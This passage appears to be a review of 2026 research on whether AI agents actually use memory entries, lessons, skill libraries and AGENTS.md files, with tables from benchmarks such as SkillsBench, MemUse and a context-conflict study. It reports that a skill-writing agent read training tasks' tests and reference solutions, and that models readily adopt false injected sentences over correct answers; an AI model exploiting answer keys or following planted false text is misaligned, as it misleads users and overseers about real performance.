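The study gives three reasons why agents neglect lessons: the lessons are too vague or don't fit the task, the model favours other parts of its context, and some tasks need no experience because the model already has the knowledge they require. To support the last reason, Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL on two more sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows how many answers out of 100 were exactly correct.

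| Change | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Raw: empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Raw: shuffle | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Raw: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Condensed: empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Condensed: corrupt | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Condensed: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
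| Condensed: filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No change raised or lowered a score by more than seven points, and the direction varied. On Musique, every change slightly lowered the larger model's score, while six of the seven raised the smaller model's.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training, but the models got more than half of the Musique questions wrong, so they can hardly have known enough. A simpler explanation is that records of other questions rarely contain the missing facts. This result also can't explain why agents use records more than lessons, since neither made a difference here.

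### What the gradients add

To examine the second reason, that models favour other parts of the context, Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL's prompt into the standing instructions, the lessons, the raw records and the current run. They then used the internals of the Qwen3 models to estimate how strongly each part influenced the agent's last action.

They describe the method as Integrated Gradients, but to save memory they used an approximation. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, e_i. The gradient of the loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the action, shows how much L would change if someone changed those numbers slightly. The score of a part S of the prompt is the average size of the gradient over its tokens:

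score(S) = (1/|S|) Σ ‖∂L/∂e_i‖, summed over the tokens i in S

The lessons scored low throughout the network, whether intact or spoiled. The raw records had a moderate, steady influence, and the current run dominated the later layers. All five models tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, showed this pattern.

This agrees with the other results, but it is weaker evidence than changing the entries. The measurement covers only the prompt before the last action. If a lesson sent the agent to the right cupboard at step 2, the lesson's influence at step 20 would be counted under "current run", because by then the agent's history contains what it found. Averaging over tokens can also hide the influence of a lesson in which only a few words matter.

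Individual failures support the first reason, poor lessons, but it can't be the only one. In ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, so a larger model should write better ones. The larger Qwen3 models succeeded more often, yet corrupting their lessons still made little difference.

### Success can stay level while actions change

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by whether behaviour changes, but they mostly measure whether the agent succeeds. An agent's behaviour could change without changing its success rate. It could take a different route to the same result, or start succeeding on ten tasks and start failing on ten others.

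Their analysis of failures suggests that this happens. They collected WebArena tasks on which the agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures by cause. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, 45.2% of these failures came from distraction from the task, 32.3% from relying on wrong assumptions, and 22.6% from jumping to conclusions. Those percentages require at least 31 cases. The other three groups require at least 22, 15 and 16 by the same arithmetic, so the agent failed only with lessons on at least 84 of the 584 tasks, assuming one run per task.

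Success was still higher with lessons in every group, so more outcomes must have changed from failure to success than from success to failure. In total, more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. Some would have changed anyway, because the agent samples its actions, but most of the changes don't show up in the average.

In one of these cases, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent with lessons recalled a lesson not to open an order's details when the total is already visible. It read $2,126.32 from the list, for an order dated October 2022. The agent without lessons opened an order and answered $365.42. A model judge failed the $2,126.32 answer as incomplete and passed the $365.42 answer.

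The lesson clearly affected what the agent did, since the agent cited it and followed it. The judge's verdict is more doubtful. Another case in the same appendix dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the answer the judge passed was about the wrong year.

The study therefore shows that the content of lessons made little difference to average success in these designs, but not that agents never act on lessons. To establish that, Zhao and colleagues would have had to compare the actions agents took from the same starting point with the original lessons and with the spoiled ones.

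### Following each entry through 8,000 runs

*Delivered, Not Used*, from November 2026, examines agents' actions directly. Its tool, MemUse, is used to examine recordings of finished runs for what the agent did with each entry it received. A program reconstructs the exact text of the entry that reached the model and everything else the model could see at that moment. A second model then judges whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new to the agent, and whether the agent used it and with what result.

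The comparison with what the agent could already see is essential, because an action that matches an entry may have another source. In the paper's example, an entry says that a function called fetch() needs a delay between retries. It reaches the agent at step 6, and at step 7 the agent adds the delay. The verdict depends on what the agent did at step 4:

| At step 4, the agent... | Verdict on the entry |
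|---|---|
| planned to add a delay | Not used, because the agent's own plan explains the action |
| asked whether the retries need a delay | Undetermined |
| only printed the code, which has no delay | Used |

The judge must cite the steps that support its verdict. It must also read every step in which the agent could have used an entry before calling that entry unused. A program checks this and sends incomplete answers back.

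The researchers applied MemUse to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in Python software. The agent, running on gpt-6-luna, worked through all 500 in a fixed order, four times with each memory set-up. MemGovern offers a fixed collection of cards about past software repairs. Mem0 extracts memories from the agent's own conversations. The researchers tested two versions of it, one of which could also share memories between projects. TencentDB inserts general working principles and catalogues of skills into every call.

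| | MemGovern | Mem0, with sharing | Mem0, without sharing | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 73.4% | 72.7% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Relevant entries delivered | 1,247 | 571 | 571 | 4,118 |
| Relevant entries unused | 51.3% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| Entries acted on | 112 | 121 | 160 | 321 |
| of which helped | 84 | 86 | 108 | 143 |
| of which harmed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| of which had no effect | 3 | 8 | 9 | 44 |
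| of which had an unclear effect | 15 | 25 | 41 | 132 |

The agent repaired 73.0% without any memory, and every memory set-up scored within 0.4 points of that. Most of the entries the agent received were irrelevant, and it did not use 51–80% of the relevant ones. Some of these unused relevant entries only repeated what the agent could already see, but about half in Mem0, 59% in MemGovern and 90% in TencentDB contained something it could not. The two versions of Mem0 had similar results because the agent never asked for the shared memories.

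An entry can help an agent even if the task still fails. In one run, a MemGovern card led the agent to fix how SymPy, a mathematics library, tests whether one set is a subset of another. The card also advised fixing a related equality test, but the agent chose not to, and the task failed. In another run, a TencentDB skill about a different fault led the agent to the wrong part of a program, but the agent noticed after a few steps and repaired the right part.

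Of the 383 runs in which an entry helped, 89 (23.2%) failed, compared with about 27% of all runs. Most of the 383 runs, 260, were on tasks that the agent always solved without memory. On tasks it never solved without memory, 73 of the 79 runs with helpful entries still failed. Based on task difficulty, one would expect about 285 of the 383 runs to succeed, and 294 did. Even this small surplus may be inflated, since the judge could see the rest of each run and may have found benefits more easily in runs that went well.

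An entry's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would help or do harm. The available evidence contradicted only three of the 16 harmful entries. Ten entries with false claims still helped, for instance because testing a suggested fix revealed the real cause of the fault.

These verdicts are observational, because nobody reran the agent without the entry. An entry counts as "used" if the judge found evidence of use in the recording, and as "unused" otherwise. An entry that made one repair seem more promising than another, but left no evidence of this in the recording, would count as unused. The judge also saw the reference solution for each task, though not whether the agent's repair had passed. Seeing the solution may have helped it recognise relevant entries, but the results therefore don't show how well MemUse works without a known solution. The researchers didn't measure how often people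 would agree with the judge.

### Relevant text against irrelevant text

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested its library of 216,938 skills against a placebo. Each model attempted programming and data tasks with no skills, with three skills found by keyword search, and with a placebo of three irrelevant skills of matching length.

They also tried tasks that no model could solve from general knowledge. Some required following arbitrary rules, such as an invented way to compute a checksum, that appeared only in a skill written for the test. Others asked for details of particular scientific studies, such as doses and sample sizes, found in real skills in the library. No model solved any of them without the right skill. The last two columns show how many the models solved with it.

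| Model | No skill | Skills from search | Irrelevant skills | Invented rules, right skill supplied | Study details, right skill supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

On the ordinary tasks, retrieved skills did no better than irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly worse with retrieved skills than with none, but irrelevant text lowered its performance nearly as much. The models had little room to improve because Sha and colleagues left out kinds of task that a model could not solve at all by itself.

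The last two columns are the clearest evidence in these studies that models use the content of entries. The correct answer depended on information that only the skill contained, and models given the placebo scored zero. But these models answered in one attempt, without using tools or observing results, and the study details required little more than finding a number in a text. An agent has to recognise for itself that an entry applies, perhaps many steps into a task.

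The keyword search also scored zero on the study details. The right skills were in the library, but the search covered only their titles and returned general programming guides. In a normal deployment, these failures would look like the model ignoring its skills, even though it never received the right one.

### Forty-nine changed results behind an average of 0.6 points

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) ran a similar comparison with nine model configurations and 56 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, querying databases, statistical analysis and writing structured reports. The control was a skill about setting up office supplies, with the same length and layout.

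The models passed 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the data-science skill and 66.9% with the office-supply skill. None of these differences is statistically significant. Removing the skills' examples or reference notes made no significant difference either.

With the data-science skill in place of the office-supply skill, the average differed by only 0.6 points, but the result changed for 49 of the 504 combinations of task and model. Of these, 26 changed from fail to pass and 23 from pass to fail.

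Chance can't easily explain so many changes. Huang ran every combination three times and took the majority result. The three runs disagreed in only 6.6% of the combinations in the main experiment. Chance reverses majorities most often when a model has even odds of passing, where three runs disagree 75% of the time and the majorities from two sets of three runs differ 50% of the time. Reversals should therefore be at most two-thirds as common as disagreements, or about 4.4% (22 of the 504 results). The skill's text must have caused some of the other changes, although new wording can change a close decision even if the model doesn't use its meaning.

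In one case the model clearly did use the meaning of a skill's reference notes. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown", but the notes recommended copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. The output followed the task and passed when the model didn't have the notes, but followed the notes and failed when it did. A person could have predicted this error by comparing the notes with the task.

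Huang then added a sentence telling the model to follow the task whenever the task and the skill conflicted. This fixed 12 of the 23 results that had been correct without a skill and wrong with it. But it broke eight results that had been correct both with and without a skill, and four that had been correct only with one. Most of the new failures were formatting errors, so the added sentence may have weakened useful parts of the skill along with the harmful ones.

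Extra text can also hurt performance when the model doesn't appear to use it. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) let models decide when to search a small library of skills. For each task on which a model retrieved a skill, they compared its result with its result on the same task without access to the library. For the two models they examined most closely, they also replaced the skills with other text. The table shows the change in success on those programming tasks, in percentage points.

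| Text returned by the search | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| Deliberately misleading skills | −9.1 | −17.2 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −5.0 |

For both models, the normal skills did slightly more damage than the misleading ones. If the models had relied on the advice, the misleading skills should have done the most. A judge model also reviewed the cases where a model failed with a skill but succeeded without one. Its most common finding was that the answer showed no clear sign of the skill.

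Cho and Park chose these two models because both had done especially badly with skills, so the size of the losses isn't typical. Searching itself may also have caused part of the harm. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, sometimes left fragments of its search commands in its final answer.

### Why written rules can still change what happens

Wang and colleagues found in their masking experiments that written rules can raise or lower success. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because the two groups changed different things. Zhao and colleagues spoiled all of an agent's lessons at once and measured average success. If half of the lessons help on a given task and half hurt, spoiling them all may not change the average. Wang and colleagues masked selected rules for each task, which avoids some of this cancellation.

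How easily a model could guess an entry's advice probably matters too. A typical ExpeL lesson advises the agent to refine its search when the results are unrelated, which a capable model will do anyway. A rule such as "capture and check each response" when repeating calls that change data is more specific, and breaking it can cause an error that the agent doesn't notice. Sha and colleagues invented rules that no model could guess, and most of the models followed them almost perfectly. This explanation fits the results, but no study has tested it by varying how guessable an entry is while keeping the agent and the tasks the same.

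It does suggest a better test for the lamp shop. Since the agent may apply a 30-day limit without any rule, a developer could change the limit to 17 days in a test copy of the system and ask repeatedly about a lamp delivered 20 days ago. If the agent refuses to pay far more often than it does under the 30-day rule, it is using the number in the entry. If it keeps paying at the same rate, editing that rule is unlikely to change its decisions.

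## Do readable knowledge bases improve an agent's results?

Readable knowledge bases often improve an agent's results on specialised work. Skills that experts write commonly raise success rates by 10 to 25 percentage points, provided the agent receives the right ones. Skills that agents write for themselves without testing have mostly failed to help.

### Skills that people prepared

For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They estimate that 81 would take a human specialist an hour or more. Each task comes with curated skills, which contributors wrote from experience or took from public collections. The skills may teach a method for a class of problems but must not contain the answer to the task.

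Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills installed and three times without, and a fixed program checked the results. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 percentage points (GLM 5.1).

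The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. This fits the idea that an entry matters most when the model could not have guessed its content. In one task, the agent had to use river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skills, one of 54 runs succeeded. The agent succeeded in 37 of 54 runs when it had a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods. Li and colleagues did not test placebo skills of matching length, but added text alone could hardly have caused such a large increase.

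The average probably overstates what a typical user would gain, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks during review if skills made no measurable difference to them. They also chose skills from the best quarter of those available. On their 12-point quality scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

Results were worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues read some of the failed runs and describe, for example, skills that led the agent to follow an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked. That explanation is plausible, but the largest loss was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be due to chance.

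More text did not bring larger gains. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, those with four or more gained 10.1, and the five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7. But these are different tasks, so the figures don't show that shortening a given skill would improve it.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills, and a second session tried to solve the task with them.

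| Model and harness | No skills | Agent's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points, while the agents' own skills cost them 8.1 to 11.5.

Bad advice was only part of the problem, because in ten of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined, the solving agent never listed, read or mentioned the new skills. All ten used Codex or Gemini CLI. The agents' failure to use the skills explains why the skills didn't help, but not why the agents did worse than they had with no skills.

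With Claude Code, writing the skill and solving the task happened in the same run and could interfere with each other. On a task about exporting a 3D scene, the agent produced a correct file while still studying the problem. Its instructions were not to solve the task yet, so it left the file in a temporary folder, and the run ended before it finished writing the skill.

Some of the skills also contained mistakes stated as fact. One agent had to work out the mass of a scanned object. Its skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres, and a script to convert them. Both solving runs used the script and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. The error is easy to trace, since a person can find the sentence and delete it. However, the researchers changed the checking program ten days later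 to also accept the millimetre reading, so the agent's assumption may have been reasonable.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) reports that an earlier, 86-task version of SkillsBench found no average benefit from self-written skills. The larger losses in the current version may partly reflect a new procedure. Li and colleagues started with a task format that allowed only one continuous session, then replaced it to separate writing the skills from solving the tasks. The set of tasks also changed, so the two results are not directly comparable.

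Other experiments also found little or no effect. Bek and colleagues tested agents on investment tasks, using nine models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Self-written skills raised the average score by 0.5 points out of 100, which is not statistically significant, and nearly doubled the number of tokens the agents used. Curated skills raised it by 16.2 points, but the agents given them also had working calculation tools that the other agents lacked. Both averages exclude Phi-4, which scored zero throughout.

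### Testing a skill before keeping it

An agent can write useful skills if it tests them and sees what goes wrong. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, built a system that does this in a loop:

1. An agent attempts training tasks with the current skill.
2. A second agent, running on the same model, reads the transcripts and looks for the cause of a failure.
3. The second agent writes one or two revised skills and measures how well each works.
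4. A reviewer that has not seen the second agent's reasoning accepts or rejects each revision.
5. The second agent chooses which version to keep and whether to continue, up to a limit of four revisions.

Tao and colleagues used 83 SkillsBench tasks and a newer model than any in the original study, GPT-6 Luna.

| Skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| The agent's own, untested | 42.9% |
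| From SkillEvolver, an earlier system of this kind | 54.5% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| From Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Curated skills therefore still help on a newer model, though the gain here is smaller, at 10.9 points. Untested skills again did not help. Skill∞ also outperformed curated skills with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%), and in another harness, OpenCode (56.9% against 53.3%).

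Much of the 4.3-point lead comes from five mathematics tasks, where Skill∞ scored 92% and the curated skills 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the lead was about 1.3 points, and the curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. When writing skills, the second agent could also read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, whereas SkillsBench contributors had to keep answers out of theirs. For the 3D scene, for example, the agent took the rule for grouping the parts from the code that generates the correct answer.

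The second agent's own instructions are also a skill, which it revises in the same way. Its original instructions were to accept a revision that only equalled the old score if the revision addressed a failure it had diagnosed. It then added a requirement to check that the new runs showed progress on that failure. It accepted 83% of tied revisions with the original instructions and 54% with the improved ones. A reader of the new rule could have predicted this drop, although other parts of the instructions had also changed. Skill∞ reached only 55.9% with the original instructions.

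### When the agent has to find the right skill

SkillsBench installs the relevant skills for each task, but a company with thousands of skills can't do this by hand. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made the test more realistic in steps, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and 34,198 public skills.

| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
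|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with orders to open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, opened if the agent chooses | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| A search of the collection, with the curated skills added | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| A search of the collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over using no skills falls from 20.0 points to 15.8, then 4.7, and then 3.0. In the last setting, the other two models do slightly worse than with no skills.

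When Claude had only the curated skills and could choose which to open, it opened all of them in only 49% of runs. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant skills, that share fell to 31%, and the success rate fell to 43.5%. Searching for skills added another source of error, because even the best search method placed only 65.5% of the right skills among its first five results.

Opening a skill was not always enough, either. Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs when it could choose, and ordering it to open them all made no difference. Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills is usually not the main obstacle in SkillsBench. They tested newer models and installed only relevant skills, so their conclusion doesn't contradict the losses Liu and colleagues found with a large collection of skills.

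Liu and colleagues also think the curated skills are too close to the tasks. In one example, an agent has to count the days on which rivers flooded. The three skills for this task explain how to download water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds, and supply code for counting the days. Together they amount to instructions for the task, though none contains the answer.

An agent can recover some of the loss by trying the task first and then rewriting the skills it found. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the curated skills were in the collection, but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Claude gained nothing when the curated skills were absent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it had found, and 65.5% after rewriting them. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt at each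 task rather than from the rewritten skills.

### Opening a skill and following it

Success rates don't show whether an agent failed to open a skill or opened it and then departed from it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measure the two separately, with 79 public skills and 177 tasks. Each run receives a score:

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

Here g is 1 if the agent opened the right skill and 0 otherwise. C is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out, and B is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. An agent that opens the right skill, carries out 60% of the steps and respects 80% of the prohibitions scores 0.66. An agent that never opens it scores 0, even if it completes the task.

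Han and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses. The best average score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. Four of the models show how much the harness matters:

| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Steps followed after opening | Opened the skill, Codex | Steps followed after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 63% | 97% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 64% | 88% | 63% |
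| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 59% | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 59% | 68% | 30% |

In Claude Code, DeepSeek followed skills almost as well as GPT-5.5 but opened them a third as often. A developer who saw only DeepSeek's failures might reword the instructions, even though the agent had usually not read them.

Han and colleagues tried to keep only steps that a model would not take without the skill, but they seem to have only partly succeeded. In Claude Code, DeepSeek carried out an average of 44% of the required steps across all its runs. It opened the skill in only 32% of those runs, so it must have carried out roughly a third of the steps in the runs where it had not read the skill. A step that matches a skill is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed it, just as a correct 30-day refund is weak evidence that the agent used the shop's rule.

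Adding other skills to the library made agents less likely to open the right one. Most of the drop came as the library grew from one skill to ten, and there was little further change up to 30. Agents that missed the right skill usually opened none, and rarely opened a wrong one. However, on 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but did not need the skill, the models that used skills best tended to open them more often.

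The study also compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the right skill with runs of the same task and model without any skills. Agents that scored above about 0.5 on skill use completed more of the task than they did without skills, and those below it completed less. Han and colleagues conclude that following part of a procedure is worse than not following it at all, because the agent commits to an unfamiliar tool or format and doesn't finish the procedure. The comparison can't establish this by itself, because an agent that loses track of the task for an unrelated reason will both skip steps and fail.

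### Instructions that agents obey without benefit

The harness automatically puts an AGENTS.md file into a coding agent's context, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. If agents failed only because they couldn't find their instructions, these files should help.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this on two sets of Python tasks in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). The first set has 300 tasks from well-known projects that have no files like AGENTS.md. The second has 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked with no file, with a model-generated file or, in the second set, with the developers' own.

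| File | Tasks | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | 300, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated by a model | 138, less familiar projects | −2.0 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138, less familiar projects | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The true effect of the developers' files (p = 0.21) could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to +6 points, so a modest benefit is possible. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, which are older than those in SkillsBench.

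The agents took the files into account. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Use of project-specific tools followed the same pattern. With a file, the agents also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the added cost.

An instruction can therefore cause an action without improving the result. Installing a package with uv instead of another tool rarely determines whether a repair works. If the lamp shop had a rule to greet customers by name, a developer could trace every greeting to that rule, but deleting it would not change any refunds. Such rules can still be useful. A project may want everyone to use the same tools, and a test of whether the repair works doesn't measure that.

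Other parts of the files contained information the agents could easily find themselves. Eight of the 12 files written by developers included an overview of the code, and most of the models wrote one whenever they generated a file. Yet agents with a file were no quicker to reach the code that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini was slower because it took several steps to look for the file and reread it, even though the text was already in its context.

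Gloaguen and colleagues found that having stronger models write the files did not solve the problem. When they gave the two weaker models files generated by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, success rose by 2 points on the well-known projects and fell by 3 on the others. Removing particular kinds of instruction from the generated files made no difference. They recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

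### Tasks fixed and tasks broken

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) counts gains and losses separately because they can cancel out in an average. The agents answered 94 questions about US Treasury documents and carried out 392 spreadsheet tasks. The models were MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in its own harness. Each agent worked once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, which different tools had written from the same record of failures.

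This gives 4,374 comparisons between a run with skills and a run without. In 553, the agent failed without skills and succeeded with them. In 324, the reverse happened, which Tank and Nama call a regression. The net gain is 229 successes, or 5.2 percentage points. Every library caused regressions on between 2 and 41 tasks in each set.

Tank and Nama compared the transcripts of the 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and sorted them by cause:

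| Cause | What happened | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding displacement | The agent followed a skill and took the wrong table, year or definition | 59 |
| Osmosis | The agent opened no skill, but the descriptions in its context seem to have changed its answer | 14 |
| Grounding and verification displacement | The agent took a wrong input and also skipped a check of its answer | 3 |
| Other | No clear cause | 5 |

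One question was about how much US spending on public works changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax read 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With a skill for navigating the documents, it read 949 instead of 549, subtracted correctly, and answered 542. Tank and Nama conclude that the skill led the agent to the wrong figure, but 949 and 549 differ by only one digit, so the agent may just have misread the right one.

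The larger difficulty is that each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Even if skills had no effect, some results would change by chance, about equally often in each direction. If all 324 regressions were due to chance, about as many of the gains would be too, leaving about 229 real gains and no real harm. The counts alone can't rule this out, though Huang's repeated runs on data-science tasks show that a skill can turn a correct result into a wrong one.

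The same problem weakens the evidence for osmosis. Claude answered one question about customs duties correctly without skills, then gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, without opening any skills. Tank and Nama attribute this to the words "revised" and "customs" in the skills' descriptions. But all three libraries are compared with the same single run without skills, so if that run was correct by luck, the task would look like a regression for all three. GPT-5.4-mini opened skills in at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks and still had 88 gains and 73 regressions, which is close to what chance would produce. A developer could test for osmosis directly by comparing repeated runs with no library, with only the descriptions, and with the full skills.

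The strongest result is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the spreadsheets, where all three libraries raised success by 11 to 12 points. These are the only three of the 18 net effects that remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even these gains may not carry over fully to new work, because the skills came from failures on the same tasks that Tank and Nama used for testing.

In 32 of the 243 regressions on spreadsheets, the agent's formula was right, but the checking program could not calculate it. For example, one task asked for a list of entries beginning with "PK". Without skills, GPT-5.4-mini used a formula that the program could calculate, and all nine cells passed. With skills, it used a different formula that gives the same nine values in a full spreadsheet program, but all nine cells failed. A developer who rewrote the skill because of this failure would have been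 changing an entry that had caused no error.

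## What happens when an entry contradicts what the model has learned?

Current models usually follow an entry that contradicts what they learned in training, even if the entry is false. How often they do so depends on their instructions, on whether they have already given an answer, and on how well they learned the subject in training.

A model can ignore a correct entry because its weights favour a different response, as when the lamp agent refuses a refund because its training made refusal the usual response. It can also follow an entry that it could have recognised as wrong, for example by refusing a refund because of a delivery record dated 30 February. Telling the agent to rely more on its entries should make the first error less likely but the second more likely, and telling it to rely on them less should do the reverse.

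### One right answer, two possible sources

Suppose an entry reads "Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*", and an agent that receives it correctly names Nolan as the director. The film is famous enough that any large model has already learned this, so the entry duplicates something in the weights. A tester could hide a duplicate entry from the agent but can't hide the copy in the weights.

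The developer can instead change the entry, as in the test with the 17-day refund limit, for instance by replacing Nolan with David Nutter. If the agent then answers "Nutter", it follows the entry when the entry and its weights disagree, and if it still answers "Nolan", it relies on its weights.

An agent may well answer "Nolan" without the entry and "Nutter" with the false one. Either the original entry or what the model had learned was then enough to produce "Nolan", so the developer can't attribute that answer to just one of them by removing or changing the entry. The developer still learns that deleting the entry wouldn't change the answer, but a mistake in it would reach the user.

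### False sentences about films

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports tests of this kind on five models. The 450 questions were mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film or wrote a book. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it into a confidently worded sentence.

In the first condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In the second, it answered the question from memory and then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, it was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Every column of the table except the first shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

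| Model | Right answer with no text | False sentence first | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 41% |
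| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 63% |

The models often didn't know the right answer, and in those cases they had little reason to reject the sentence. But ignorance can't explain the second column. Claude had answered 234 of the questions correctly without any text, yet it adopted all but about four of the 450 false answers, so it must have abandoned at least 230 correct answers.

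The last column shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini can resist a false text but don't by default. (The paper's own rates for this condition are higher, apparently because they exclude replies that matched neither answer.) A developer therefore needs the standing instructions as well as the entry to explain why an agent followed a false entry.

Most of the models were also more resistant to the false answer when they had already answered the question, especially on famous subjects. The closed models became more resistant only when their earlier answer appeared in the conversation as their own turn. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 84.0% of the time in that case, compared with 98.2% when a single message told it what it had answered before. An agent that states a fact before looking it up may therefore be harder to correct than one that looks it up first, though Jeripity Venkata did not test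 agents.

Older studies seemed to disagree on this question. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written around the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a swapped name clashes with the rest of its passage, which makes the model less likely to accept it. This is plausible, but the new experiments didn't vary how well the false answer fit its passage, and the two older studies also used models from different years.

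No simple mechanism inside a model seems to settle such conflicts. Researchers have found that some attention heads, small components that move information between words, favour the context, while others favour learned facts. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads changed roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

### Rules that go against habit

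Many rules in a knowledge base conflict with a model's habits rather than with facts it has learned. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, has 160 computer and robot tasks built around arbitrary rules. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules. In one task, the agent has to tidy up song titles, and the rule requires all capitals, all lowercase, or a capital for the last letter only. An agent that acts out of habit can follow the rule in at most one version.

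The best agents can follow such rules. When given the rule in writing, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.8% of the 110 computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 75.5%. Three models also attempted 37 of these tasks both without a rule and with each of the three rules, after watching a video of that rule. The table shows how many they completed.

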